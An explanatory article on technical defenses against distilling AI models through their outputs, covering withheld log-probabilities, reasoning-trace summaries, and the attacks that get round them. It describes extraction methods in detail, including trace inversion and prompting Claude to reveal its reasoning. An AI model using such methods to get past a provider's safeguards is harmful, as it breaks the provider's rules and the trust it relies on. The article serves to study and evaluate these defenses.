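# Technical defenses against distilling AI models through their outputs

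## How distillation works and what a defense can try to do

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own large, expensive models by having them answer many questions and training a smaller student on the answers. The student picks up much of the teacher's skill and costs far less to run. The method also works on someone else's model. A set of questions and a way to save the answers are enough to begin, and the teacher's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can stay on their owner's servers.

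That is a problem for a provider, the company that runs a teacher and sells access to it. Providers generally forbid customers to build competing models from the outputs. In 2026, American companies and then the US government accused several Chinese laboratories of doing so in bulk through fake accounts. A distiller is anyone who trains a student on a provider's outputs without permission. Technical defenses against distillation are the provider's attempts to prevent that training, spoil it, or recognize its results afterwards.

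### Training on a teacher's answers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.06, and spread the rest among the other tokens. Engineers usually work with the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities (about −0.11 for "Canberra" and −2.81 for "Sydney"). Adding the log-probabilities of successive tokens gives the log-probability of the whole text.

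In the original, technical sense of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's entire set of probabilities at each step. From a question about Australia's capital, the student learns that the answer is Canberra and also that Sydney is a far more plausible mistake than Toronto. Commercial providers do not expose that much through an API, the interface through which customers' programs send requests. For that reason, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this form of distillation is impossible against their models.

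What people now call distillation is plainer: supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text. The distiller collects prompts, saves the teacher's answer to each, and trains the student to predict those answers token by token. If x is the prompt, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the teacher's answer and p is the probability that the student gives to a token, training adjusts the student's weights to shrink the quantity

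loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)].

A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss. Once training has raised that probability to 0.9, the same token adds only 0.11. At each position the student sees only the token that the teacher produced and none of the alternatives, so the distiller compensates with more data. According to Lambert's course notes, RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, Stanford Alpaca, an early public dataset from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens.

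That is a rise from roughly 200 tokens per prompt to more than 8,000, because OpenThoughts 3 is a reasoning dataset and reasoning takes many tokens. Current models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) explains that a trace shows the student how to break a hard problem down, as well as the answer. The student can also learn to predict each step from the steps before it. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes traces as a prime target for distillers. Most large providers now withhold these traces, which are then known as hidden reasoning.

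A distiller can also use a strong teacher model to invent new training tasks, clean up data the distiller already has, or grade the student's work, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. These uses matter for defense because a measure that spoils reasoning traces does little to affect a grade between one and ten.

After fine-tuning, distillers usually go on to reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems itself, is rewarded when it succeeds, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to the reward. Most commonly, a program checks the result, for instance by running the student's code against tests. CNAS notes that a student that has first imitated good solutions can solve more of the practice problems and so earns rewards on harder ones. But the student must generate its own attempts rather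 than take them from a teacher, and according to Lambert, generating them accounts for most of the computation in reinforcement learning.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The company attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It detected the campaigns from repetitive prompts and coordinated timing across accounts.

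The reported numbers then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), the company attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot from May to July, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. These counts come from the accuser's own logs, and an exchange is not the same as a training example. For example, most of the more than 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) over ten days in June were used to clean up text that Zhipu had already collected.

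On September 8, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published the US government's own account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement" to it. The agencies also objected that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure had "made DeepSeek a global story", according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026).

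Some of the dates in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, long after R1.

The response from the accused side has come mainly from the Chinese government. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and described distillation as widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). The ministry added that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms*. After the September advisory, it replied that the charges had no factual or legal basis (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson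 responds to US cybersecurity advisory*). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) published a Chinese expert's rebuttal in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

The point that distillation is common practice has some merit. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert recalls that when a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, Musk answered "Partly." Lambert adds that Nvidia's Nemotron models derive in large part from Chinese models. However, those Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and the Frontier Model Forum counts distillation under a permissive license as authorized. Lambert thinks the offense is in the methods used, such as false identities and tricks that extract hidden reasoning, and that "abuse" would be a better word for it than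 "distillation".

The most specific rebuttal answered US officials' claim in July that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable 5 had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked about having trained a frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, is dated June 9, so the gap may have been nearer five weeks. That is still very short for training a whole model, though perhaps long enough for a late round of fine-tuning. The agencies repeated the charge in September. Two days later, Anthropic reported that the campaigns it had attributed were aimed at its Opus models, an older line.

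### How much distillation matters

Nobody outside the labs can say how much the students gained. In February, Lambert argued that distillation helps a lab a lot with skills for which it has no training data of its own, and only slightly with others. He judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax, enough to improve a model's later training meaningfully. By comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had 20 billion. Quantity is a crude measure of the benefit, though, because researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher's outputs makes a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

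He went further in a later post, *How distillation is used today*, written after Kimi K3 appeared. He wrote that a distilled dataset gets the student's reasoning started during fine-tuning, and that a long process of filtering, generating more data and reinforcement learning follows. As laboratories spend more on reinforcement learning, the distilled data contributes a smaller share of the final performance. He also thought that Fable 5 had probably come out too late to influence K3. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (beren, 2026) similarly argues that frontier outputs are a very good way to get reasoning started, but that Chinese laboratories would not slow down much without them.

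CNAS takes the opposite view, mainly because it infers that firms in a cutthroat market would be unlikely to go to such lengths for nothing. It also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the whole fine-tuning set for DeepSeek's R1 came to 6.4 billion tokens, far fewer than Lambert's 150 to 400 billion. Anthropic states in its September report that, in its own research, distillation gave significant gains from fewer exchanges than the laboratories had collected.

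Measuring how much distillation helped a Chinese model would require training the model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS concedes that no outside analyst has what is needed to do this and that the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models does not help much either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than in abstract puzzles, but this pattern could be explained equally well by distillation of those skills or by greater investment in them.

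Lambert's point about the stages of training still holds, but his word "negligible" referred to 150,000 exchanges. Anthropic has since counted about 80 times that many from DeepSeek in two weeks.

If distillation mainly provides a head start, a defense that works delays the distiller and raises its expenses more than it limits how capable the student model can become. The delay should be longest in fields where the distiller has little data of its own.

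### What a defense can aim at

A provider can try to make its outputs less useful for training. The simplest way is to withhold the most instructive parts, such as log-probabilities and reasoning traces. The alternative is output perturbation, which changes the teacher's text or probabilities so that a student learns less from them while a reader still gets a useful answer. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers do this selectively, by subtly altering their responses to suspected distillers.

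Another aim is to make the student traceable. The provider leaves a statistical mark in the teacher's text, or trains the teacher to show some unusual behavior, and later looks for it in a suspect model. This does not make the student less capable. Its value depends on what the provider can do with the proof. The law is unsettled, and some of the experts Shen quotes point out that copyright does not cover a model's output.

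The provider can also try to stop the collection of outputs by verifying customers, limiting how much they can request, and finding and closing accounts that harvest in bulk. This leaves the answers intact for everyone who keeps access, but burdens the customers whom the provider checks or wrongly bans.

### Specifying the attacker

Whether a defense works depends on the attacker. Libon and colleagues at ETH Zurich found that researchers had tested output perturbation almost entirely against a distiller who sends each prompt once, saves the text and trains on it unfiltered. They propose that every claim about a defense should state a three-part threat model, (Q, D, P), that describes the attacker's means.

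Q is the query budget, the number of requests the distiller can make, and D is the data budget, the number of distinct prompts available. They are separate because good prompts take a lot of work to produce, while sending another request only means paying for it and accepting some risk of detection. Earlier work had treated them as one number. If Q is larger than D, the distiller can ask the same question several times and keep the best answer, but if Q is smaller, it has to choose which prompts to send. Neither budget includes filtering, editing and training on the distiller's own computers, since the provider has no control over them.

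P is the interface profile, which describes how the distiller can interact with the teacher. It covers what the distiller can send (the prompt, sampling settings, and sometimes the opening words of the answer), how the provider changes the output before returning it (filtering, shortening, or summarizing), and what the distiller receives (text alone, or also log-probabilities and tool calls). Profiles differ between companies and change over time. For example, Anthropic once let customers write the opening words of Claude's answer but removed the option with Claude Opus 4.6. In the group's own experiment on one defense, modest changes to the assumed attacker reversed the conclusion.

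The framework fits output perturbation most directly, but it also applies to the other aims. Rate limits and account bans reduce Q, and a distiller who faces a watermark must also avoid being recognized. Published tests use much smaller budgets than real campaigns do. The experiment used 5,231 prompts, whereas Anthropic counted nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak of Alibaba's campaign.

Three questions apply to every defense. The first is how much it reduces what the student gains from distillation. The usual measure is the performance gap between a student trained on defended outputs and an identical student trained on ordinary ones, but the distiller still benefits if the defended outputs improve the student at all. Lambert observes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so a distiller blocked from one model may lose little by switching to another. For defenses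 meant to make distillation traceable, the corresponding measure is how reliably the provider can identify a student without wrongly flagging other models.

A defense can also make the teacher less useful to legitimate users. A fall in the teacher's test scores measures only part of this loss. It doesn't reflect the harm to developers who need log-probabilities, readers who want to check the reasoning, or customers whose honest work resembles harvesting. This resemblance is common. The Frontier Model Forum notes that every extraction method it describes also has benign uses.

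Evaluators also need to know what it takes to get around the defense, whether that is more requests, more prompts, another channel, or just some free processing on the distiller's own computers. They therefore have to test it against an adaptive attacker, a distiller who knows or suspects the defense and changes methods in response. Such distillers already exist, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI, which report that the Chinese companies look for countermeasures by checking the quality of the answers they collect.

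## Withholding or altering token probabilities

A provider can return only the teacher's text or include log-probabilities with it. Customers use log-probabilities mainly to judge how sure the model is of an answer, but these values also give a student model more to learn from at every token. Several providers no longer return them with their newest models.

### What the probabilities add

Suppose only four tokens can follow "The capital of Australia is". The table shows their probabilities under the teacher (p_T) and under a half-trained student (p_S). The student gives Toronto a higher probability than Sydney.

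| Token | p_T | p_S | −log p_S | Push from one sampled "Canberra" | Push from all four probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.51 | +0.40 | +0.30 |
| Sydney | 0.06 | 0.04 | 3.22 | −0.04 | +0.02 |
| Melbourne | 0.03 | 0.16 | 1.83 | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| Toronto | 0.01 | 0.20 | 1.61 | −0.20 | −0.19 |

With text alone, the loss at this position is −log p_S(y), where y is the token that the teacher drew: 0.51 for "Canberra" and 3.22 for "Sydney". With the whole set of probabilities, the distiller can use

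loss = −Σ_v p_T(v) log p_S(v),

which adds up the same quantity over every token v in the vocabulary, weighted by the teacher's probability. In the example this comes to 0.90 × 0.51 + 0.06 × 3.22 + 0.03 × 1.83 + 0.01 × 1.61 = 0.72. Researchers call the single token a hard label and the set of probabilities a soft label.

The last two columns show how a training step changes the student's logits, the raw scores that the software converts into probabilities. The hard label "Canberra" lowers the logit of every other answer, including Sydney. The soft label raises Sydney's logit a little and lowers Toronto's, because this student rates Sydney too low and Toronto too high.

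On average, though, the two losses agree. If the teacher answered many times, the mean of −log p_S(y) would approach 0.72, because the teacher draws each token about as often as its probability implies. Training on sampled text therefore moves the student in the same direction but with more noise, which a larger dataset reduces.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* that soft labels also require the teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens. Otherwise, the teacher's probabilities will not line up with the student's vocabulary. The researchers chose students from the teacher's own model family for this reason. A rival company whose model has a different vocabulary would have to convert the probabilities first, but it could use text without conversion.

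### Returning less

If the provider returns no probabilities, the distiller has only hard labels. Returning only the few most likely tokens' probabilities is a common compromise, but those few can hold most of the teacher's probability. In the example, the top two tokens hold 96%. Rounding removes finer distinctions. To one decimal place, the four probabilities become 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, so Melbourne looks as unlikely as Toronto. A provider can also add random noise, but the errors have no consistent direction, so they tend to cancel out over a large training set.

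Providers first restricted token probabilities to prevent the extraction of facts about the model itself, rather than distillation. Two 2024 papers, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* by Carlini and colleagues and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* by Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, showed that these probabilities reveal details such as the width of a model's internal layers. Libon and colleagues write that log-probabilities were widely available early on and that many providers have restricted them because of such extraction.

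### What the main APIs return now

OpenAI returns no log-probabilities with GPT-6 Astra, according to the September 3 entry in its *Changelog* (2026). For the wider family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from any request in which the model reasons before answering. This also rules out log-probabilities from GPT-6.1 Sol, which always reasons. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning switched off, and the instruction implies that they can then return log-probabilities.

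Developers found that support for log-probabilities varied across the GPT-5 series. One user in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tried GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. All four returned the log-probability of the chosen token. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five top candidates, but the other three produced a server error when asked for two or more. Another user later got 20 candidates from GPT-5.4. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirmed that a request for 20 had also worked on the older GPT-4.1 nano.

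Google has more than once changed whether its Gemini models return log-probabilities. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for the chosen token and its top alternatives on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, users later complained that the feature had disappeared from the Gemini 2.5 models without an announcement. Others reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that it had stopped working overnight on the newer models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a user called J_Kvt then asked whether this was deliberate. A reply on Google's developer forum stated that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities and are working as intended. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

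Google has also rationed them. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer reached the daily maximum after three requests.

Anthropic's API has no such option, and it rejects a request to Claude Sonnet 4.6 that asks for log-probabilities.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can compute every token probability, and some hosting companies pass these probabilities on to customers. Amazon's Bedrock service returns log-probabilities for both the prompt and the answer when customers import Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, according to *Unlock model insights with log probability support for Amazon Bedrock Custom Model* (2025). LangChain, a library for building AI applications, has a setting that requests a chosen number of top log-probabilities per token from Fireworks, another hosting company.

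OpenAI gives no reason for the GPT-6 limits in its changelog, and the reply on Google's forum gave none either, so it is unclear to what extent the limits were motivated by concern about distillation.

### Altering the probabilities on purpose

A provider can add errors chosen to mislead a student rather than random ones. Researchers first tried this on image classifiers, which return one probability for each category. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz introduced prediction poisoning in 2020. The defender uses its own model, called a proxy student, to estimate how an unknown student would learn. The defense estimates the direction in which the true probabilities would push the student's parameters, then alters those probabilities, within a set limit, to make the direction as different as possible.

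In 2021, Ma and colleagues instead trained the classifier itself to be a "nasty teacher". They rewarded it for correct top answers and for probabilities as different as possible from an ordinary classifier's. A student that copies these probabilities learns misleading resemblances between categories. In 2022, Mazeika, Li and Forsyth developed gradient redirection, an efficient way to compute changes to the probabilities that steer the student's training in a direction the defender chooses.

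Fang and colleagues applied the idea to language models. Their defense leaves the teacher unchanged but multiplies its logits, Z, by a matrix M, then computes the probabilities from the result, Z′ = MZ. A full matrix would need a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, which is far too many numbers to train. They therefore set M = E + AB, where E is the identity matrix and A and B are two thin matrices with a shared dimension of 32. A and B add about 0.1% to the model's parameter count.

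To train A and B, the defender shows a proxy student the same example twice, first with the original logits and then with the altered ones. Each version produces a gradient, the list of adjustments that training would make to the student's weights. If g is the gradient from the original logits and g′ the one from the altered logits, training reduces

loss = −log p′(correct token) + λ cos(g, g′),

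where p′ is the probability after alteration. The first term keeps the teacher accurate. The second turns the student's adjustments away from the direction they would otherwise take, and λ, which the researchers set to 1, controls the balance. The cosine starts at about 1, because M starts as the identity. It ended near −0.2, an angle of about 102 degrees, which means that the altered logits pushed the proxy student slightly backwards.

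The theoretical argument for this design is weaker than the experiments. It relies on the conditional mutual information I(X; Z | Y), which measures how much the logits Z reveal about the input X beyond what the correct token Y reveals. This is the information a soft label adds to the text. Fang and colleagues prove that applying any matrix M to the logits cannot increase it: I(X; Z′ | Y) ≤ I(X; Z | Y). However, the two sides are equal whenever M is invertible, since Z can then be computed from Z′, and an identity matrix plus a small correction of this kind usually is invertible. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the trained matrix removes any information. The researchers also concede that they have no rigorous proof linking the gradient term to mutual information.

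In the experiments, the teachers were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the students were smaller models from the same families. Each student trained on correct written solutions and on the teacher's probabilities for every token in them, with equal weight on both. For the standard distillation method, the table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

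| Student | Solutions only | With original probabilities | With altered probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.4 | 73.1 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8 | 62.9 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.5 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.9 | 46.3 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.4 | 24.0 | 20.1 |

The alteration lowered GSM8K accuracy by 4.5 points on average across these students and four distillation methods, and by 12 points in the worst case. On MATH-500, a harder test, the Qwen students lost 5.6 points on average, while the teacher's accuracy fell from 53.8% to 50.4%. Some students produced visibly broken output, including one that reached an answer of 794 and then printed it over and over.

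The most relevant comparison for a provider is with the "solutions only" column, because a provider can create that condition by returning no probabilities. Students trained with the altered probabilities usually scored lower than those trained on solutions only, but a distiller who noticed this could discard the probabilities and train on the text alone. For the largest Qwen student on GSM8K, the altered probabilities still raised the score by 2 to 3 points over solutions only, depending on the method, so withholding them would have been the stronger defense.

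The test also favored the defender because the proxy for the Qwen students, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, was closely related to all of them. When the distiller's student was the proxy itself, the average loss on GSM8K across both families rose to 8.8 points, which suggests that the effect depends on how well the defender guesses the student. The distiller also did not adapt to the defense, as Libon and colleagues note.

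### Why text is usually enough

Withheld token probabilities can still be estimated, because the teacher samples its text from them. Anyone can ask the same question n times and count how often a token appears. If the token's true probability is p, the estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.1, reducing the error to 0.01 takes 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.01² = 900 samples.

Taking 900 samples is practical for a yes-or-no question but impractical for longer answers, because those samples cover only one token position in one text. If Alibaba had used all 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it for this kind of counting, it would have measured about 168,000 positions, or roughly 20 reasoning traces of the length found in OpenThoughts 3. To measure a later position, the distiller would also need the teacher to continue from exactly the same preceding words, and not every API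 lets customers write the start of an answer.

A distiller has little reason to estimate withheld probabilities by sending the same prompt 900 times. Training on sampled tokens (hard labels) gives, on average, the same loss as training on the full probabilities (soft labels), so 900 requests are more useful when spread over 900 different prompts, which also provide new material. For the same reason, a provider gains little by falsifying the reported probabilities if the teacher still samples its text from the true ones. Antidistillation sampling instead changes how the text itself is sampled.

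Experiments by Fang and colleagues suggest roughly how much soft labels add to text. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, comes without written solutions, so for the Qwen students the researchers had the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, write explanations and kept 15,000 that reached the correct answer. Students trained on this text alone scored 59.9%, 52.6% and 45.0%, from largest to smallest. Adding the teacher's full probabilities raised those scores by 1.4, 2.7 and 1.5 points with the best of the four methods for each student.

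These are small models on an old test, and the gain on GSM8K was larger, up to 5.7 points. Still, the campaigns against Claude support the same conclusion on a much larger scale. Anthropic offers no log-probabilities, but distillers collected millions of text outputs from its models anyway.

### The cost to users

Withholding log-probabilities mostly hurts developers who use them to measure confidence. A program that sorts documents might accept a label the model gave a probability of 0.99 and send one at 0.60 to a human reviewer. Google promoted its log-probabilities feature for this kind of classification, for autocomplete, and for testing systems that look up documents before they answer. Amazon's customers can use log-probabilities to rank alternative answers, detect invented content and check fine-tuned models.

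The forum complaints come from people with such projects. In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted log-probabilities as a confidence signal for labels received an empty list when the answer had to follow a fixed format. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, another asked for a different way to score confidence. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, a user who had relied on log-probabilities for almost a year called access to them "very, very inconsistent".

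When a provider withholds token probabilities, researchers lose a way to study calibration, meaning whether answers that a model rates 80% likely are correct 80% of the time. They also lose a direct measure of the probability a model assigns to a given text. They can still estimate these probabilities by repeated sampling, but each estimate takes hundreds of requests.

The loss is smaller with models that reason before answering. Their reasoning has often determined the final answer before they write it, so the answer's probability may be close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound.

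Since the fall of 2026, providers have offered decision models as a partial substitute. These models choose or score predefined answers instead of writing text. OpenAI released its Decisions API, built on GPT-6 Luna, in beta on October 6 and for general use on October 22. The developer supplies a question and the allowed answers. The service estimates the probability that a condition is true, picks one of the options, or rates the input on a scale, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

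These probabilities vary in how informative they are. In *Release*, Willison (2026) asked OpenAI's service whether a picture of two pelicans contained any mammals and got a probability of 0.0. According to Owen (2026), in *What Gemini Decision 1 means for AI classification*, Willison reported that both OpenAI's model and Jev, an earlier decision model from the company TypeSafe, answer yes-or-no questions with exactly 1.0 or 0.0. Google's Gemini Decision 1 returned graded values such as 0.92. A developer who receives only 1.0 or 0.0 cannot tell which cases are doubtful.

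Jev returns graded probabilities when it rates something on a scale. Lin (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, compared these probabilities with human judgments of whether search results were relevant and found them overconfident. Of the results that Jev scored above 0.9, people considered only 66% relevant. A two-parameter correction fitted on 2,257 examples removed much of the error. However, developers may not think to check. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, noticed people using the default cutoff of 0.50 without testing whether it suited their task.

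Decision models give a distiller no text to imitate, so they reveal less than log-probabilities attached to full answers. They could still grade a student model's answers cheaply, and OpenAI's accepts up to 400 questions per request. For honest developers who only need to classify, they may replace most of what was lost when providers withdrew log-probabilities. Researchers who want the probability of each word in a free-form answer have to use an open-weight model or one of the few closed models that still return log-probabilities.

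## Showing summaries in place of the model's reasoning

The large American providers also withhold their models' reasoning traces, which give a student model far more to imitate than log-probabilities do. The model writes its trace on the provider's servers, a summarizer condenses it, and the API returns the summary along with the unaltered answer. OpenAI calls the withheld text "protected reasoning" in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*.

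A model's final answer can reveal some of its working even when the reasoning summary is vague. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.4 mini had to find the number k for which ka + b is parallel to a − 3b, where a = (1, 2) and b = (−3, 2). The summary outlined a plan to compute both vectors, set up a proportion and solve it, but contained no results. The final answer gave the vectors as (k − 3, 2k + 2) and (10, −4) and derived k = −1/3. GPT-5.4 mini's summaries had a median length of about 592 tokens, and the hidden traces were typically about four times as long.

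OpenAI introduced the practice of showing summaries instead of the model's reasoning in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model, and named competitive advantage as one of its reasons. DeepSeek published R1's full traces in January 2025, and Anthropic and Google let users read their models' reasoning before switching to summaries in May 2025. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) report in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that all three American companies now return summaries. They found Claude's summaries the most concise and GPT-5 mini's the most verbose.

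Summaries can also leave out passwords or access keys that the model memorized in training and repeated in its trace, which is useful for reasons unrelated to distillation.

### How much students lose

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on October 12, 2026, describes the company's recent countermeasures and compares student models trained on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. The comparison used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects, with automated tests that check whether a model's code change works. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the post, a student trained on full reasoning traces scored 80.4%, and one trained on summarized traces scored 71.8%.

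The difference of 8.6 points is 43 of the 500 problems. Its standard error is at most about 2.7 points, so luck in the choice of problems is unlikely to explain it. The degree of protection depends on the student's score before distillation, which is not reported. The summaries would have removed most of the benefit of Claude's reasoning if the student had started at 70%, but less than half of it if the student had started at 40%.

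Javaheri and colleagues write that the distillation test in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report measured students immediately after fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning. If the October figures came from the same kind of test, they describe students that had received only part of the training a real distiller would give them.

In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, OpenAI compared student models trained on exact reasoning traces with others trained on high-level summaries, using coding and defensive security tasks. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that the students given exact traces performed better, even after fine-tuning and a light round of reinforcement learning. O'Shei does not report the size of the difference.

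### Rebuilding the missing reasoning

A distiller can use another model to expand summaries into full-length traces before training on them. Distillers seem to have tried similar methods already. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had prompted Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and that Moonshot had tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces.

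Zhang and colleagues tested a way to rebuild hidden reasoning traces, which they call trace inversion. They trained an inversion model to write a plausible trace from a question, its answer and, if available, a summary of the reasoning. The training data came from an open-weight model, whose reasoning is fully visible. They then applied the inversion model to a stronger model's outputs. The student trains on the rebuilt traces and the stronger model's answers, as it would on real traces.

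To measure how much this recovers, the researchers first treated DeepSeek's R1 as if its traces were hidden. They wrote their own summaries of its reasoning and trained the rebuilding model on traces from a much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters. They then trained each version of the student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 10,000 questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. JEEBench contains physics, chemistry and math problems from an Indian entrance exam, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

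| Training data for the student | MATH-500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 |
| R1's answers | 61.0 | 21.6 | 25.4 |
| R1's answers and summaries | 63.0 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| Answers and traces rebuilt without summaries | 66.4 | 29.7 | 26.2 |
| Answers and traces rebuilt with summaries | 71.8 | 36.3 | 30.9 |
| Answers and R1's real traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 |

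JEEBench is the most informative column, because even the real traces barely raised this student's score on MATH-500. The real traces raised the JEEBench score by 15.4 points, compared with 8.0 points, about half as much, for traces rebuilt with summaries and only 1.4 for those rebuilt without them. Zhang and colleagues describe the 36.3% score from traces rebuilt with summaries as matching the 43.7% from real traces, but a gap of 7.4 points is too large to call a match. In this test, hiding the traces protected part of R1's skill, but the summaries exposed much of the rest.

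Training directly on summaries and answers left the student worse than it was before training. A provider that tests its defense this way will overestimate the protection, because a distiller who first reconstructs the reasoning traces can train a better student from the same API responses.

The researchers next tested GPT-5.4 mini, whose traces are actually hidden. The weak model again supplied the examples for rebuilding, and the student scored 73.2% on MATH-500, 31.6% on JEEBench and 25.6% on LiveCodeBench. The paper contrasts the JEEBench score with the 19.7% scored by a student trained on the weak model's own traces. But compared with the untrained student, the student gained only 2.0 points on MATH-500 and 3.3 on JEEBench, and it lost 3.3 points on LiveCodeBench.

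When R1 supplied the examples instead, the scores rose to 76.0%, 43.7% and 28.9%. But a student trained on R1's own traces, without using GPT-5.4 mini, reached 72.2%, 43.7% and 33.2%. The two teachers are about equally strong on these tests, so a distiller had little to gain from the closed model. Zhang and colleagues expect trace inversion to help most when the closed model is much stronger than any model the distiller already has.

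Collecting 10,000 responses from GPT-5.4 mini cost only $173. More data improved the results in math and science. With 15,000 responses, the student scored 80.8% on MATH-500, up from its original 71.2%, although its coding score declined slightly.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Zhang and colleagues stopped after fine-tuning. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a capable distiller would continue with reinforcement learning, and that a defense should be judged by the final student. They first showed why a distiller would want both stages, using Llama-3.2-3B as a small student and a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters as the teacher. The table gives the student's scores on MATH-500 and Minerva Math, another set of competition problems.

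| Training of the student | Minerva Math | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on full traces | 13.7 | 12.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 17.3 | 14.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 23.6 | 19.4 |

Distillation added about 6 points on Minerva Math and 5 on MATH-500 to what reinforcement learning achieved alone. The researchers then tested whether summaries gave the same benefit. One model summarized the teacher's traces, keeping each step and the key results but omitting the full derivations. A second model, as small as the student and not specially trained for the task, then expanded the summaries.

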